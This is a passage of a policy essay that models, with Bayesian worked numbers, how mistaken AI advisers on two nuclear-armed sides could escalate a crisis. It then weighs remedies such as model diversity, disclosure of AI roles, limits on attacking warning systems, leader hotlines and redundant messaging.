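Suppose that after a near-collision at sea, the guardian and the rival each put the chance that the other is preparing a nuclear attack at 5 per cent. Neither is preparing one. The guardian scatters its bombers among several airfields so that a single strike can't destroy them all. A state planning an attack would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a frightened state with no such plan would do it 30 per cent of the time. The rival should raise its estimate to about 14 per cent. But its adviser has learned mostly from peacetime, when bombers rarely scatter, so it uses 10 per cent instead of 30 for a frightened state and reports a 32 per cent chance of attack.

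The rival's leader has decided to move missile launchers out of their bases to protect them if the chance of an attack exceeds 20 per cent, and now does so. The guardian's adviser has to judge whether the move means the rival plans to attack. A rival with no such plan would probably also move its launchers after seeing the bombers scatter, say 80 per cent of the time. An adviser that accounted for this would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 5 to 6 per cent, and the exchange of moves would end there.

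But the guardian may keep its own orders on a separate network that its adviser can't see. In that case the adviser treats the launchers as an unprovoked move, makes the same assumption as the rival's adviser and also reports 32 per cent. The guardian's leader sends missile submarines to sea. The rival's adviser repeats its earlier mistake and raises its estimate to 81 per cent. Each row of the table assumes that the advisers misread every earlier move.

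| Move | Who interprets it | Chance of attack if its adviser reads this move carefully | Chance of attack if its adviser misreads this move | Response to the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian scatters bombers | Rival | 14% | 32% | Rival moves its launchers |
| Rival moves launchers | Guardian | 6% | 32% | Guardian sends submarines to sea |
| Guardian sends submarines to sea | Rival | 35% | 81% | Rival considers striking first |

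In the earlier example, a leader who could destroy much of the enemy's arsenal would strike if the estimated chance of an enemy attack exceeded 60 per cent. The rival's leader would now strike, although neither side had planned to attack. If most of the guardian's missiles would survive, the threshold would be 95 per cent and the leader would wait, but one more misreading of the same kind would raise the estimate to 97 per cent and lead to a strike. Either strike would be consistent with both governments' declarations of human control.

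The rival could still correct its mistake at a late stage. If its adviser recognised the submarines as a likely response to its own launchers, its estimate of the chance of an attack would rise only from 32 to 35 per cent. Waiting would also have helped. If half of all real attacks come within a day of the bombers scattering, a quiet day would have reduced the estimate from 32 to 19 per cent, and the launchers would have stayed where they were. But a leader who believed the 32 per cent estimate would see a 16 per cent risk of the launchers being attacked in their bases during that day.

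These invented errors all increase alarm. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises Payne's tournament because its accidents, too, could only escalate a move. A real adviser might instead dismiss the bombers as routine, which would calm this exchange but leave the rival unprepared for a real attack.

In a conventional version, with warships and coastal missiles, the estimates would rise in the same way. Leaders might strike at a lower estimate because a mistake would be less catastrophic, but they would usually have more time to discover the mistake.

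A state can also make such errors less dangerous by changing its forces instead of its software. Lin points out that a state without missiles in silos would not need to launch them on a doubtful warning.

### When both sides use similar models

The two advisers in the example made the same mistake, which would be more likely if both governments had built their advisers on the same model. Suppose each adviser misreads 30 per cent of such alerts. Both will misread in 9 per cent of crises if their errors are independent, and in 30 per cent if they always err together. But the chance that at least one misreads is 51 per cent if their errors are independent, and only 30 per cent if they always err together. Similar models are therefore safer where a single misreading is enough to start a war, and more dangerous where war requires both sides to be wrong, as in the example.

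Real models probably fall somewhere in between. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, nearly every pair of models differed in how often they chose to escalate, but two models with different rates can still fail on the same cases. Even copies of a single model don't always fail together because, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes, a neural network's decisions can't necessarily be replicated. Different instructions and secret data would make the two advisers even less likely to fail together.

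When both sides use similar models, each can also more easily anticipate the advice the other will get. Before scattering its bombers, the guardian could ask its own adviser how it would interpret a rival doing the same. If the answer was "preparation for an attack", the guardian could expect the rival's adviser to give the same answer and could announce the precaution in advance. This works because the two advisers share a fault, which will also mislead the guardian when it asks about the rival's launchers. It would do better to put that question to a model from another developer, or to a person.

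Similar models may also share a mistaken view of one country. Zatsepina (2026) uses the case of Russia to argue that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, and that this could increase the risk of misperception as AI enters their decisions. If both governments' models learned mainly from American writing on strategy, both might misinterpret a Russian move in the same way. Officials in Moscow might notice, because they would know what their own government intended, but officials in Washington probably wouldn't.

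### Disclosing where the AI is

Governments could tell each other which tasks AI performs, for example that software sorts satellite images but people write the estimate of intent. Horowitz supports confidence-building measures, steps such as notification and information-sharing that make an unintended war less likely. He also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and thinks it would work best in peacetime. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI.

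Lin objects that nobody could verify limits on AI in nuclear systems. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not software, and a state could disguise the purpose of its code even from inspectors. Disclosures have the same problem, but they could still be useful when a state gains little by lying, such as when it wants its rival to know that a precaution came from a cautious procedure.

Horowitz raises the opposite problem, that an honest disclosure might reveal too much or help a rival improve its own AI. A bluffer could also learn from it which system to fool. A government could reduce that risk by disclosing the adviser's task but not its model, though the guardian would still not know which way the adviser tends to err.

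### Limits on attacking decision systems

Since a failed warning system can look like the start of a war, two governments could promise not to interfere with each other's warning and command systems, or with the advisers that interpret their data.

It would be hard to decide what the promise covered. The Arms Control Association says the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that a very large number of other networks feed into them or could. If the promise covered everything connected to nuclear command, each side could protect its conventional war planning by connecting that too. A promise limited to systems used solely for nuclear weapons would leave out many that carry nuclear warnings.

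Compliance would also be hard to check. An intruder who only wants to read a system's data may look the same as one preparing to disable it, and RAND's European study found that even an ordinary malfunction can be hard to tell from an attack. The promise might still restrain a government that worried about frightening a nuclear rival.

### Direct contact between leaders

The guardian's leader could call the rival to explain that the bombers had scattered only for protection, but an attacker would probably say the same. If a peaceful guardian would always call, and an attacker would call 80 per cent of the time, the call should lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the guardian was planning an attack only from 32 to about 27 per cent. If the guardian also brought half the bombers back, which a peaceful one would always do and an attacker would do perhaps 20 per cent of the time, the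 estimate would fall to about 7 per cent.

A call between the leaders could do more to correct a factual mistake. The rival's leader might learn that the bombers moved because of the near-collision, and ask the staff whether their AI adviser's analysis had accounted for it. But the rival might suspect that the caller's voice was an AI imitation, so the two governments would need to have tested a secure line before the crisis. A leader with five minutes to respond to a missile warning may also not have time to call.

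### One message in several forms

The guardian could send the same message as a note that an ambassador hands to the rival's foreign minister, as a list of aircraft and airfields that software can process, and as bombers parked where satellites can photograph them. People and machines could then check each version against the others.

If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of misreading each of the three forms, and the errors are independent, it will misread all three less than 3 per cent of the time. But it will misread at least one 66 per cent of the time, so a staff that reacts to the most alarming reading would be worse off with three forms than with one. A staff that went with the majority reading would be wrong about 22 per cent of the time. Using three forms would not help if one adviser processed them all and made the same mistake each time. Someone should therefore read the ambassador's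 note without first seeing the adviser's summary.

Sending a message in more forms also reveals more. The rival can use a list of airfields to choose targets, and parking the bombers in the open removes some of the protection the guardian wanted from scattering them. Repetition makes a message harder to misread, but it doesn't prevent fakery, because an attacker could send all three forms too. At least one form should therefore be something an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as bringing half the bombers back.
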